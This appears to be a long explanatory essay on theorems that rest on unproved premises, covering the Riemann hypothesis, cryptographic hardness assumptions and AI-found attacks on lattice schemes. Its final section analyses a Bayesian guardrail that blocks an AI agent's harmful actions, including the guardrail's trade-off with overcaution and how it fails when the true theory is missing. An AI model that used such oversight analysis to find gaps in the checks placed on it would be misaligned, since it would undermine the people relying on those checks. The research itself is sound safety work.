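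An OpenAI model refuted this conjecture in May 2026, the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, according to Understanding AI. The main evidence for the conjecture had been that nobody had beaten the grids in 80 years. That record depended more on which arrangements people had thought of than on which ones exist, and the best proved upper limit, a multiple of *n*^(4/3), did not rule out much better arrangements. Calculation could not have settled the matter either. For the grids, the excess in the exponent shrinks roughly like 1/ln ln *n*, which is still 0.27 at *n* = 10¹⁸, so it is hard to distinguish from a small constant excess.

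### Why mathematicians trusted the Riemann hypothesis

For real numbers *s* above 1, the Riemann zeta function is

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked about 12 trillion zeros. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because some quantities that bear on the hypothesis also grow extremely slowly. Littlewood, who knew from li(*x*) how misleading a long run of successes can be, wrote in 1962 that the hypothesis was probably false. Most mathematicians disagreed, partly because André Weil had proved a close analogue for a simpler number system in the 1940s. Sergei Stepanov found an easier proof of the analogue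 in 1969. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge's proof builds on Stepanov's, so the analogy that had made the premise credible also helped to prove it.

The generalized hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions. A Dirichlet character χ assigns a value to each whole number. The values repeat with some period *m*, and χ(*ab*) is always χ(*a*)χ(*b*). Its L-function is

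L(*s*, χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

If χ is always 1, this is the zeta function. According to the generalized hypothesis, if a zero of any such function has real part strictly between 0 and 1, that real part is 1/2.

### Miller's primality test

In 1976 Gary Miller used this premise to build a fast test for whether a number is prime. The test for an odd number *n* starts by halving *n* − 1 until the result, *d*, is odd. It then takes a base *a* between 2 and *n* − 2, raises it to the powers *d*, 2*d*, 4*d* and so on up to (*n* − 1)/2, and finds the remainder when each result is divided by *n*. Squaring one remainder and reducing it again gives the next. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is *n* − 1. Otherwise it fails.

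If *n* is prime, it passes the test for every base. In that case, Fermat's little theorem implies that the base raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, and the only remainders whose squares also leave remainder 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. A single failure therefore proves that *n* is composite (not prime).

For *n* = 2,047, *d* is 1,023. With base 2, the remainder is 1, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1 and 1,023 is a multiple of 11. So 2,047 passes. With base 3, the remainder is 1,565, so 2,047 fails and must be composite. It equals 23 × 89.

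The difficulty is knowing how many bases to try. The number 2,053 passes for every base because it is prime, but someone who doesn't know this can't rule out that the next base will show it to be composite. We know without any unproved premise that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so certainty about 2,053 takes more than 500 of them. Eric Bach showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite *n* fails for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For 2,053 that limit is 116.

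The hypothesis gives this limit through the characters. For every odd composite *n* there is a character χ, with a period no larger than *n*, such that any base with χ(*a*) ≠ 1 exposes *n*. For 2,047, we can let χ(*a*) be 1 if *a* leaves the same remainder as some square on division by 89, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if *a* is a multiple of 89. Since 25² = 625 = 7 × 89 + 2, χ(2) is 1, and base 2 fails to expose the number. No square leaves remainder 3, so χ(3) is −1. If the hypothesis holds for the zeros of L(*s*, χ), χ must take a value other than 1 by the time *a* reaches 2(ln *n*)². Someone running the test can use this limit without knowing χ.

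For a number as small as 2,053, dividing by every prime up to 45 is quicker. But for a number near 10³⁰⁰, the limit is still below a million, while a quarter of the bases is a 300-digit number.

If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is false, Miller's test can err only by calling a composite number prime. The proof shows that the hypothesis is sufficient for the test to be correct, not that it is necessary, so the test might work for every number even if the hypothesis is false.

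### The proof of November 2026

Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof covers both hypotheses. On 21 November 2026, the day after its release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof of the original hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out nine days earlier, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

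Other mathematicians checked the proofs of both the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalized form. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that a tool for comparing statements confirmed all five main theorems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) searched the source files for hidden assumptions and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

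Understanding the proof is taking longer. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explains the argument for the zeta function in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements that it doesn't fully prove, so for now its result is a conditional theorem.

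To know which conditional theorems no longer depend on an unproved premise, we need to know exactly which functions the proof covers, and the names are confusing. The American Institute of Mathematics' *The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* uses "generalized" for the version about Dirichlet L-functions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Riemann hypothesis, generalized* calls that version "extended" and uses "generalized" for a wider family. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes the Lean theorem as covering the zeta function and every Dirichlet character. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), adds that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to wider classes of functions.

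Miller's test needs the hypothesis only for Dirichlet characters, so the November proof establishes its premise. Christopher Hooley's 1967 theorem still depends on an unproved premise, because it assumes the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to the wider family. His theorem implies, for example, that for infinitely many primes *p*, the decimal digits of 1/*p* repeat only after *p* − 1 places, as they do for 7 (1/7 = 0.142857142857…). A reader who saw only "assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis" could easily think that both theorems were now unconditional.

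### What the conditional theorems gained

The proof lets people be more confident in Miller's test, but it changed none of the test's answers. Every number that a correct run of the full test identified as prime was prime, whether the run was in 1976 or 2026. Before the proof, someone with a credence of 0.99 in the generalized Riemann hypothesis could have a credence of only 0.99 that the test never errs. The remaining doubt is about the proof, the program and the machine.

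The practical effect is small, because people had found ways to do without the premise. In 1980 Michael Rabin proposed choosing the bases at random. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of them, so its chance of passing for 40 random bases is below one in 10²⁴, whether or not the hypothesis is true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that is always right, needs no unproved premise and runs in polynomial time, which means its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits. That power is about six for the best proven version and about four for Miller's test. Proving the premise therefore does give a faster test that is always right, but few users needed one. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) describes the proof's consequences for cryptography as "nothing at all".

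Hardy and Littlewood showed in 1924 that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture up to *x* grows at most slightly faster than √*x*. That is now a theorem, so any exceptions must be very rare. But it doesn't rule them out, and a single one would make the valve machine open.

Some conditional theorems were useful long before 2026. Miller's result showed that a fast test exists if the hypothesis is true, which gave researchers good reason to look for one that needed no premise. Another conditional theorem helped prove a conjecture of Gauss's about factorisation, which isn't unique in some number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number measures how badly uniqueness fails, and Gauss conjectured that, for systems built from the square roots of negative numbers, it eventually exceeds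 any limit. Erich Hecke derived this from the generalized Riemann hypothesis in a proof published in 1918, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn derived it from the assumption that the hypothesis is false. Since one of the two assumptions had to be true, the two results together proved the conjecture, 92 years before anyone knew which assumption was true.

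## Hardness assumptions in cryptography

Cryptography has relied on conditional guarantees in practice for longer than any other field. The premise X is usually a hardness assumption, which states that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. Nobody has proved any of the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets people send each other secrets without having met. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, meaning that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. That question has been open since 1971, so cryptographers can't expect to remove the premises from their theorems soon, as number theorists did for some results that first relied on the Riemann hypothesis. They judge a premise mainly by who has tried to break it and how far those people got.

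### Rabin's scheme

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that reading its messages is as hard as factoring. The public key *n* is the product of two secret primes. The sender writes the message as a number below *n*, squares it, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. If *n* is 77, the message 10 becomes 23, because 100 = 77 + 23.

The key's owner knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can work with each prime separately. The number 23 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, as do the squares of 3 and 4. It leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, as do the squares of 1 and 10. Combining these possibilities gives four numbers whose squares leave remainder 23 when divided by 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner picks the one that makes sense as a message.

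Suppose someone writes a program that finds one of these four square roots without knowing the primes. Anyone could then use the program to factor *n*:

1. Choose a random number, say 10. Square it and find the remainder, 23.
2. Give the program only the 23. It returns 10, 32, 45 or 67.
3. Suppose it returns 45. The squares of 45 and 10 leave the same remainder, so 77 divides 45² − 10², which equals (45 − 10) × (45 + 10), or 35 × 55. But 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, so each of them must contain one of its two prime factors.
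4. Find the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which is 7. Euclid's algorithm does this quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

If the program returns 32, the difference from 10 is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, a factor of 77. The answers 10 and 67 don't yield a factor. The program has no information about which of the four numbers we started with, so each attempt succeeds with probability one half, and the chance that 20 attempts all fail is below one in a million.

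This argument is a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard. It therefore gives a conditional guarantee that if factoring is hard, nobody who sees only the public key and an encrypted message can recover a randomly chosen message. The converse also holds, because anyone who can factor *n* can decrypt every message by the owner's method. So Rabin's scheme is secure against this attack if and only if factoring is hard, as with the valve machine with a single lock.

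"Factoring is hard" needs to be stated more exactly, because some numbers are easy to factor, including 77 and every even number. The premise is that when a key is made by multiplying two large random primes, no feasible algorithm has more than a negligible chance of recovering them. This is false for attackers with a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) recounts.

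### What the theorem leaves out

Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, written for the AI safety institute MIRI, lists several gaps in such guarantees. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption scheme, soon noticed that an attacker can break Rabin's scheme by tricking the owner into decrypting a message the attacker has chosen. The attack follows the same steps as the proof, with the owner in place of the imaginary program. The attacker picks 10, sends 23 and persuades the owner to reveal the decrypted result. If the owner answers 45 or 32, the attacker can factor 77 and read all past and future messages.

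The theorem remains true, because it covers only attackers who never see a decryption. Cryptographers have since adopted stronger specifications, in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of anything except the target message. But attackers have found other sources of information. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by studying the error messages it returned. Others have recovered keys by measuring a computer's power consumption or radiation, which most security proofs don't model.

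Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme. Muehlhauser takes this case from Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who have long criticised the phrase "provable security". More recently, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models found a mistake in the published proof for the encryption scheme KINDI and produced a working attack.

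### How much security a reduction loses

A reduction also limits how much easier it can be to break the scheme than to solve the underlying problem. Suppose that solving the problem takes at least *H* operations, and the reduction turns any attack on the scheme into a solution that takes *L* times as much work as the attack. Then an attack must take at least *H*/*L* operations. A reduction is tight if *L* is small. Rabin's is very tight because the program succeeds after two attempts on average, so *L* is about 2. If *L* were 2⁴⁰ and *H* were 2¹²⁸, a number of operations far beyond any computer, the theorem would guarantee only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ operations. A loose reduction allows for an attack much faster than solving the problem, but doesn't prove that one exists.

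This matters for the schemes now replacing those based on factoring. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM relies on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points. In an example from Quanta Magazine, the lattice consists of (101, 19), (235, 44) and every point that can be reached by adding and subtracting them, and the task is to find a point near (0, 0). One answer is (2, 1), which is seven times the first point minus three times the second. A simple method works in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast one for hundreds of dimensions.

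Many lattice schemes use a related problem called learning with errors, or LWE. The attacker sees many linear equations in some secret whole numbers, calculated modulo a fixed number, each with a small random error. School algebra would reveal the secrets if there were no errors, but the errors grow each time the attacker combines equations to eliminate an unknown, until they hide the answer. The coefficients are all random in unstructured LWE, while the structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, generate many equations by shifting one set of coefficients. This makes keys much shorter but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. The number of blocks of shifted coefficients in each equation is called the rank, which is 1 in Ring-LWE and 2 to 4 in the Module-LWE that ML-KEM uses.

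Daniel Bernstein, who designed the elliptic curve used in many of today's key exchanges, criticises the case for ML-KEM in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog. The scheme's designers said its security is based on the hardness of Module-LWE, but they concede on page 19 of their documentation that the reduction is "non-tight". They didn't give a number for how loose it is. Bernstein presumes they left it out because it would look frightening. That is speculation about their motives, but without the number nobody can calculate a security level for ML-KEM from the reduction.

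Bernstein has exploited such a gap in FrodoKEM, an unstructured lattice scheme with a reputation for caution. In its smallest version, each encrypted message hid a random value of 128 bits, so guessing a particular one could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. But if people sent 2⁴⁰ messages to the same key, an attacker could encrypt 2⁸⁸ guesses and compare each result with all of the messages. The expected number of matches is

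2⁸⁸ × 2⁴⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 1.

The usual way of extending a proof from one message to many loses a factor equal to the number of messages, and this attack exploits that entire factor. Bernstein considers an attack of this size feasible today, though much too large for an academic demonstration. The attack disproved one of FrodoKEM's official security claims without weakening LWE itself, and the designers renamed that version and released a revised one.

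Supporters of ML-KEM also cite a theorem that turns a method for solving random instances of Module-LWE into one for solving every instance of certain lattice problems. This is reassuring because keys are random, and random instances of a problem can be easy even if some instances are very hard. But the loss in this reduction is so large that the theorem applies only to schemes much larger than ML-KEM, whose largest version has dimension 1,024. According to Bernstein, Joel Gärtner's complete 2023 proof for the simpler, unstructured case needs a dimension far above 10,000.

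Such theorems also exist outside lattice cryptography. In Rabin's scheme, a program that finds square roots of random remainders modulo *n* can be used to find a root of any remainder. To find a root of 23 when *n* is 77, we can multiply 23 by the square of a random number, say 2² = 4. This gives 92, which leaves remainder 15. The program finds a root of 15, such as 20, and dividing by 2 gives 10, a root of 23. This reduction adds almost no computation, so it works at every key size.

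### Which assumptions deserve trust

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how someone could refute them. His definitions amount to a public contest that someone could win if the assumption were false. For factoring, a referee publishes random products of two large primes, and anyone who finds the factors wins. The referee can check an answer with one multiplication, so Naor calls the assumption efficiently falsifiable. In his other classes checking takes longer, and in the least falsifiable class the referee may have to run the attacker's whole program.

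Some assumptions have no known contest that could refute them. One is that, for any program able to produce a certain pair of numbers, another program can extract a third number used to make them. To refute this, a critic would have to show that some program produces such pairs but no other program can extract the third number from it, and no set of correct answers would show that. Such an assumption can still be disproved mathematically, and in 2004 Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio disproved one with an argument that relied on another hardness assumption.

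Naor's classes rank premises by how easily people could demonstrate that they are false, not by how likely they are to be true. A public contest also exposes a false premise only if someone who can solve the challenge submits a solution, and an intelligence agency that could factor large numbers would have good reason to keep quiet.

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai argued in a 2016 position paper that cryptographers should also be able to state their assumptions without mentioning a scheme. "This scheme is secure" can be an efficiently falsifiable assumption, because a referee could publish a key and an encrypted message for anyone to try to break. But nobody learns anything from a proof that the scheme is secure if the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai worried that researchers were introducing complicated new assumptions that were nearly this circular, because the assumptions were hard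 to separate from the schemes built on them. An assumption that meets their criterion might be, for example, that no efficient algorithm solves random instances of a problem with easily checked solutions, or that none can tell samples from two given distributions apart.

A problem that can be stated independently of any scheme can attract people who have no interest in the schemes that rely on it, and several schemes can benefit from their scrutiny. But an assumption tailored to one scheme can also earn trust. The assumption behind RSA was introduced with RSA itself in 1977 and became respectable because many people studied it for decades afterwards. Rejecting every tailored assumption would have ruled out RSA, so whether an assumption is tailored is more useful for deciding how much scrutiny it still needs than for deciding whether to reject it.

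### SIKE, whose premise was false

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition to find encryption that resists quantum computers, used a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes the method as two secret walks through a huge network whose points are elliptic curves. Alice and Bob start at the same point, take separate walks, and publish their endpoints. Each then takes a second secret walk from the other's endpoint, arranged so that they arrive at the same curve, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees the endpoints but not the routes. To make the second walks meet, Alice and Bob must also publish some information about their first walks.

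In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used that information to recover the walks. Their attack broke the lowest security level in 62 minutes on a laptop and the highest in just under a day. Another expert soon cut the times to about ten minutes and a couple of hours.

The theorem that SIKE is secure if its problem is hard is still true, but it's useless now that the problem has turned out to be easy. Solving the problem reveals the shared key, so the scheme can't be secure without the premise. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* notes that the attack didn't make it easy to find walks between elliptic curves in general, so schemes that don't publish SIKE's extra information survived. SIKE's theorem had always needed the stronger premise that finding the walks is hard even with that information. Someone who heard only that SIKE relied on walks between elliptic curves could easily have assessed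 the weaker premise instead.

SIKE's 11 years without an attack were weaker evidence of its security than they seemed. Jeffrey Hoffstein, a mathematician quoted by Quanta Magazine, says that even when enough people have tried for long enough, someone may find a new algorithm tomorrow. The attack on SIKE uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, and once Castryck and Decru noticed the theorem, they needed only a day or two to work out the attack. Even Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this kind of cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces in Kani's theorem, hadn't thought of combining the two.

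In the previous round of the competition, Ward Beullens had broken the signature scheme Rainbow in a weekend, also by analysing its mathematics in a new way. Both schemes used different mathematics from most of their competitors, which was part of their appeal but probably also meant that fewer people had examined them.

### HAWK, whose premise weakened

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme, which lets people check who wrote a message. An attacker who wants its secret key must solve a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, which asks for the hidden transformation between two lattices. Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden report in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* that cryptographers introduced this version in 2022 to build HAWK, so it was the kind of premise Goldwasser and Kalai warned about. In 2024 another group found a fast attack on the same problem in number systems other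 than HAWK's.

In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that an attacker who found a suitable symmetry in the lattice could halve the size of the problem, but nobody knew of such a symmetry for HAWK. NIST asked researchers to study the assumption more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry after about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000.

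For HAWK-256, a small version meant only as a target for attackers, Anthropic estimates that recovering a key takes an expected 2³⁸ operations. That is down from 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that the technical paper doesn't contain this pair of numbers. For one step of the attack, the paper's table shows a fall from 2⁶² to 2³⁸ or from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵², depending on what is counted. The result isn't in doubt, though, because the attack recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server, in the sort of contest Naor had in mind.

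For the versions meant for use, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both attacks are still infeasible. The number of operations also still grows exponentially with key size, so the premise that no efficient algorithm solves the problem still stands. But a guarantee for a particular key size needs a numerical premise, such as "this takes at least 2¹⁵⁰ operations", and those premises turned out to be false.

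The reasoning that connects HAWK's security to the problem still works with the smaller numbers, so the designers could have restored the margin by roughly doubling the size of the keys. HAWK would then have lost much of its advantage over competing schemes. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). The attack doesn't apply to ML-KEM or to lattice schemes in general.

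### Structured and unstructured lattices

The structured lattices behind ML-KEM had already lost some credibility. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the theorem for Ring-LWE assumes certain problems are hard on ideal lattices, which have the most structure, while the theorem for Module-LWE assumes this for the less structured module lattices. Bernstein recounts how quantum algorithms made progress against ideal lattices. In 2009 Craig Gentry used ideal lattices in a well-known scheme for calculating with encrypted data. In 2025 Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song presented the details of a fast quantum attack on the standard form of that scheme. Their analysis of the attack's speed is conditional on a conjecture in number theory, for which Bernstein considers the evidence overwhelming.

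Bernstein concludes that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices as a foundation, so the theorem offers little reason to trust Ring-LWE. Ring-LWE could still be hard even if ideal-lattice problems are easy, because the reduction runs from those problems to Ring-LWE. *Beyond LWE* similarly treats the quantum algorithms as important for the theoretical foundations but not for security at practical sizes.

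The designers of ML-KEM's predecessor chose higher ranks in 2017 partly because of this progress. But the theoretical difference between the ranks is limited. As *Beyond LWE* explains, Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo showed how to turn Module-LWE of rank *k* and modulus *q* into Ring-LWE with modulus *q*ᵏ and larger errors. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, so at rank 3 the resulting Ring-LWE modulus is about 37 billion. A fast method for solving that Ring-LWE problem with the larger errors would also solve the Module-LWE problem. In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether the difference between rank 1 and the higher ranks would last.

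On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results found by its unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some structured problems, including versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a report in Slovak, adds that Anthropic published Lean proofs of the main claims. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

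An invented example shows how such an algorithm can be both a breakthrough and useless in practice. Suppose that the old attack on a lattice of dimension *n* takes 2^(*n*/4) operations and a new one takes 2^(5(log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 1,024 the new attack is much slower, taking 2⁵⁰⁰ operations compared with 2²⁵⁶. At *n* = 4,096 it is much faster, taking 2⁷²⁰ operations compared with 2¹⁰²⁴. Repeatedly doubling the key size would therefore add security much more slowly against the new attack than against the old one.

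In the real case, the difference at practical sizes is even larger. Root.cz reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who assessed the papers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of the signature standard ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the minimum number of quantum bits, which would take far more atoms than the observable universe contains. Either way, nobody could run the attack. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group expects improvements soon, and that it considers the key question to be whether these could ever threaten the actual standards.

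The broad premise weakened for structured lattices, because the quantum security of the versions that the algorithm covers does not keep growing rapidly with their size. The premise for the key sizes in use held, because older attacks are still the best at those sizes. The reduction from Module-LWE to ML-KEM also remains valid, with the same unstated loss. Knodel (2026) makes the general point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a standardised scheme. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

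Confidence in unstructured lattices went up. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theory behind them, and the company reported finding no better quantum attack on the mainstream unstructured schemes and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a statement in which the review group called this "meaningful evidence" for the unstructured schemes. The group also urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent, which would help others judge how much evidence a failed search provides. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the group, told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more.

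### Combining schemes

The review group recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and using hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Past failures support using hybrids. Nobody predicted which premise would fail next, but a single discovery rarely breaks two unrelated ones. Kani's theorem, for example, led to the attack on SIKE but has no bearing on lattice-based schemes.

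Google's Chrome browser has used such a hybrid since 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Switches to ML-KEM for Post-Quantum Cryptography Defense* (2024). The hybrid combines ML-KEM with X25519, a key exchange based on an elliptic curve. The browser and the website agree on one secret with each method and then mix both secrets into a single key. An attacker who learns only one secret still can't calculate the key.

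Combining the schemes helps only if an attacker has to break both. In Chrome's arrangement, the key is safe if either premise is true. If someone instead encrypted the same message separately with each scheme and sent both versions, an attacker could choose which one to break. The message would then be safe only if both premises were true, so adding the second scheme would make it less secure. For signatures, the recipient has to accept a message only if both signatures are valid, or a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme.

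If an attacker has a large quantum computer, this hybrid's security depends entirely on ML-KEM, because Shor's algorithm would break X25519. Until then, X25519 still protects users if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. Bernstein adds that it also helps when the new software has bugs. Most ML-KEM libraries have already needed patches because their running time could reveal secrets. He compares the extra layer, which adds almost no overhead, to a seatbelt, and opposed a proposal in June 2026 to standardise ML-KEM on its own for secure web connections. Supporters replied that no known attack exploits ML-KEM's module structure to do better than general lattice methods. Bernstein pointed to a February 2026 paper that uses this structure to save a few bits of work. The saving is small, but it shows why a list of known attacks is a weak argument for removing a safeguard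 with so little overhead.

The elliptic-curve premise also came into question in early December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned of unspecified AI discoveries. Google and Mozilla then began to abandon website certificates that use P-256, a different elliptic curve from the one in X25519. According to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that Google or Mozilla believed anyone could break P-256 in practice. If the discoveries extend to the curve in X25519, Chrome's hybrid will lose much of its protection against ordinary computers, just as people have become less sure of structured lattices.

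Combining two quantum-resistant schemes that rest on different assumptions would avoid the dependence on elliptic curves. For signatures, one option is to combine a lattice scheme with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on the strength of hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. SLH-DSA signatures are much larger than lattice signatures, so many developers preferred lattices. The review group wants NIST to standardise more public-key schemes of diverse design, even if they are less efficient.

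The group also recommends building systems in which people can quickly replace a broken scheme. This works well for signatures, because a website can switch to a new scheme before anyone forges signatures under the old one. It doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can decrypt them once the premise fails. A message that must stay secret for 30 years therefore needs a premise that will hold that long.

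## Premises about learning systems

Cryptographers can publish an exact hardness assumption and invite anyone to refute it. Safety theorems about AI need premises about things that are harder to state precisely, such as what the world is like, what training does to a neural network, and how well people judge arguments.

### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects the dangerous ones. Nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm, so the guardrail uses a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives probabilities for the next observation and for harm from a proposed action. Each theory also starts with a credence, its prior, which Bayes' rule updates on the observations so far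 to give its posterior.

One theory on the list is correct, but it is not known which. Always relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but a single badly wrong theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore uses a shortlist. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if the probability of harm under any shortlisted theory exceeds a chosen threshold.

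Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist. In that case, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest probability given by any theory on the shortlist.

Here is an invented case with three theories about a pump that has a warning light:

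| Theory | Prior | Chance that the light is on at a check | Chance that full power bursts the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose C is true, α is 0.01, and the guardrail rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. By bad luck, the light is off at the first three checks. The posteriors are now about 0.77 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.04 for C. Averaging the three theories gives a 1.6% chance of a burst, so a guardrail that used the average would allow full power. The shortlist still includes C, so this guardrail rejects full power.

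C drops off the shortlist only if its posterior falls below 0.01, which would happen if the light were off six times in a row. The proof limits the chance that this ever happens, by any sequence of checks:

1. Take 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. For C it starts at 1/0.2 = 5. If the light is on at the first check, it falls to 2.83, and if the light is off, it rises to 8.25. Since C is true, these have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 2.83 + 0.4 × 8.25 = 5. The same holds at every later check: on average, the number never rises.
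2. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that if a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy a share with that price, sell at *k* times the purchase price and expect to make a profit.
3. For C's posterior to fall below 0.01, the number has to pass 100, which is 20 times its starting value. So the chance that C ever leaves the shortlist is at most 1/20.

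None of these steps requires the observations to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory when observations are independent and come from a fixed source, but they consider independence unrealistic.

This safety comes with overcaution. If A were true, C would still have a posterior of 0.011 after ten typical checks, with the light on in two of them, and the guardrail would still be blocking a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues observed the same trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten levers whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and an unusually high reward made the machine explode. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rejected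 few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings had the same prior, so a 90% guarantee requires α below about one in 10,000, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The theorem also limits only the risk of each action. Even a guardrail that used the true theory could allow 25 actions in a row with a 10% risk each, which would make the chance of at least one explosion 93%.

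### Realizability and the charge of circularity

The theorem's central premise is realizability, which means that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Suppose the designers of the pump's guardrail had left theory C, the true one, off the list. The light is on at 60% of checks. B's figure of 40% is closer to that than A's, so the posterior settles on B. The guardrail then estimates the chance of a burst at 2% when it is actually 30%, and allows the action.

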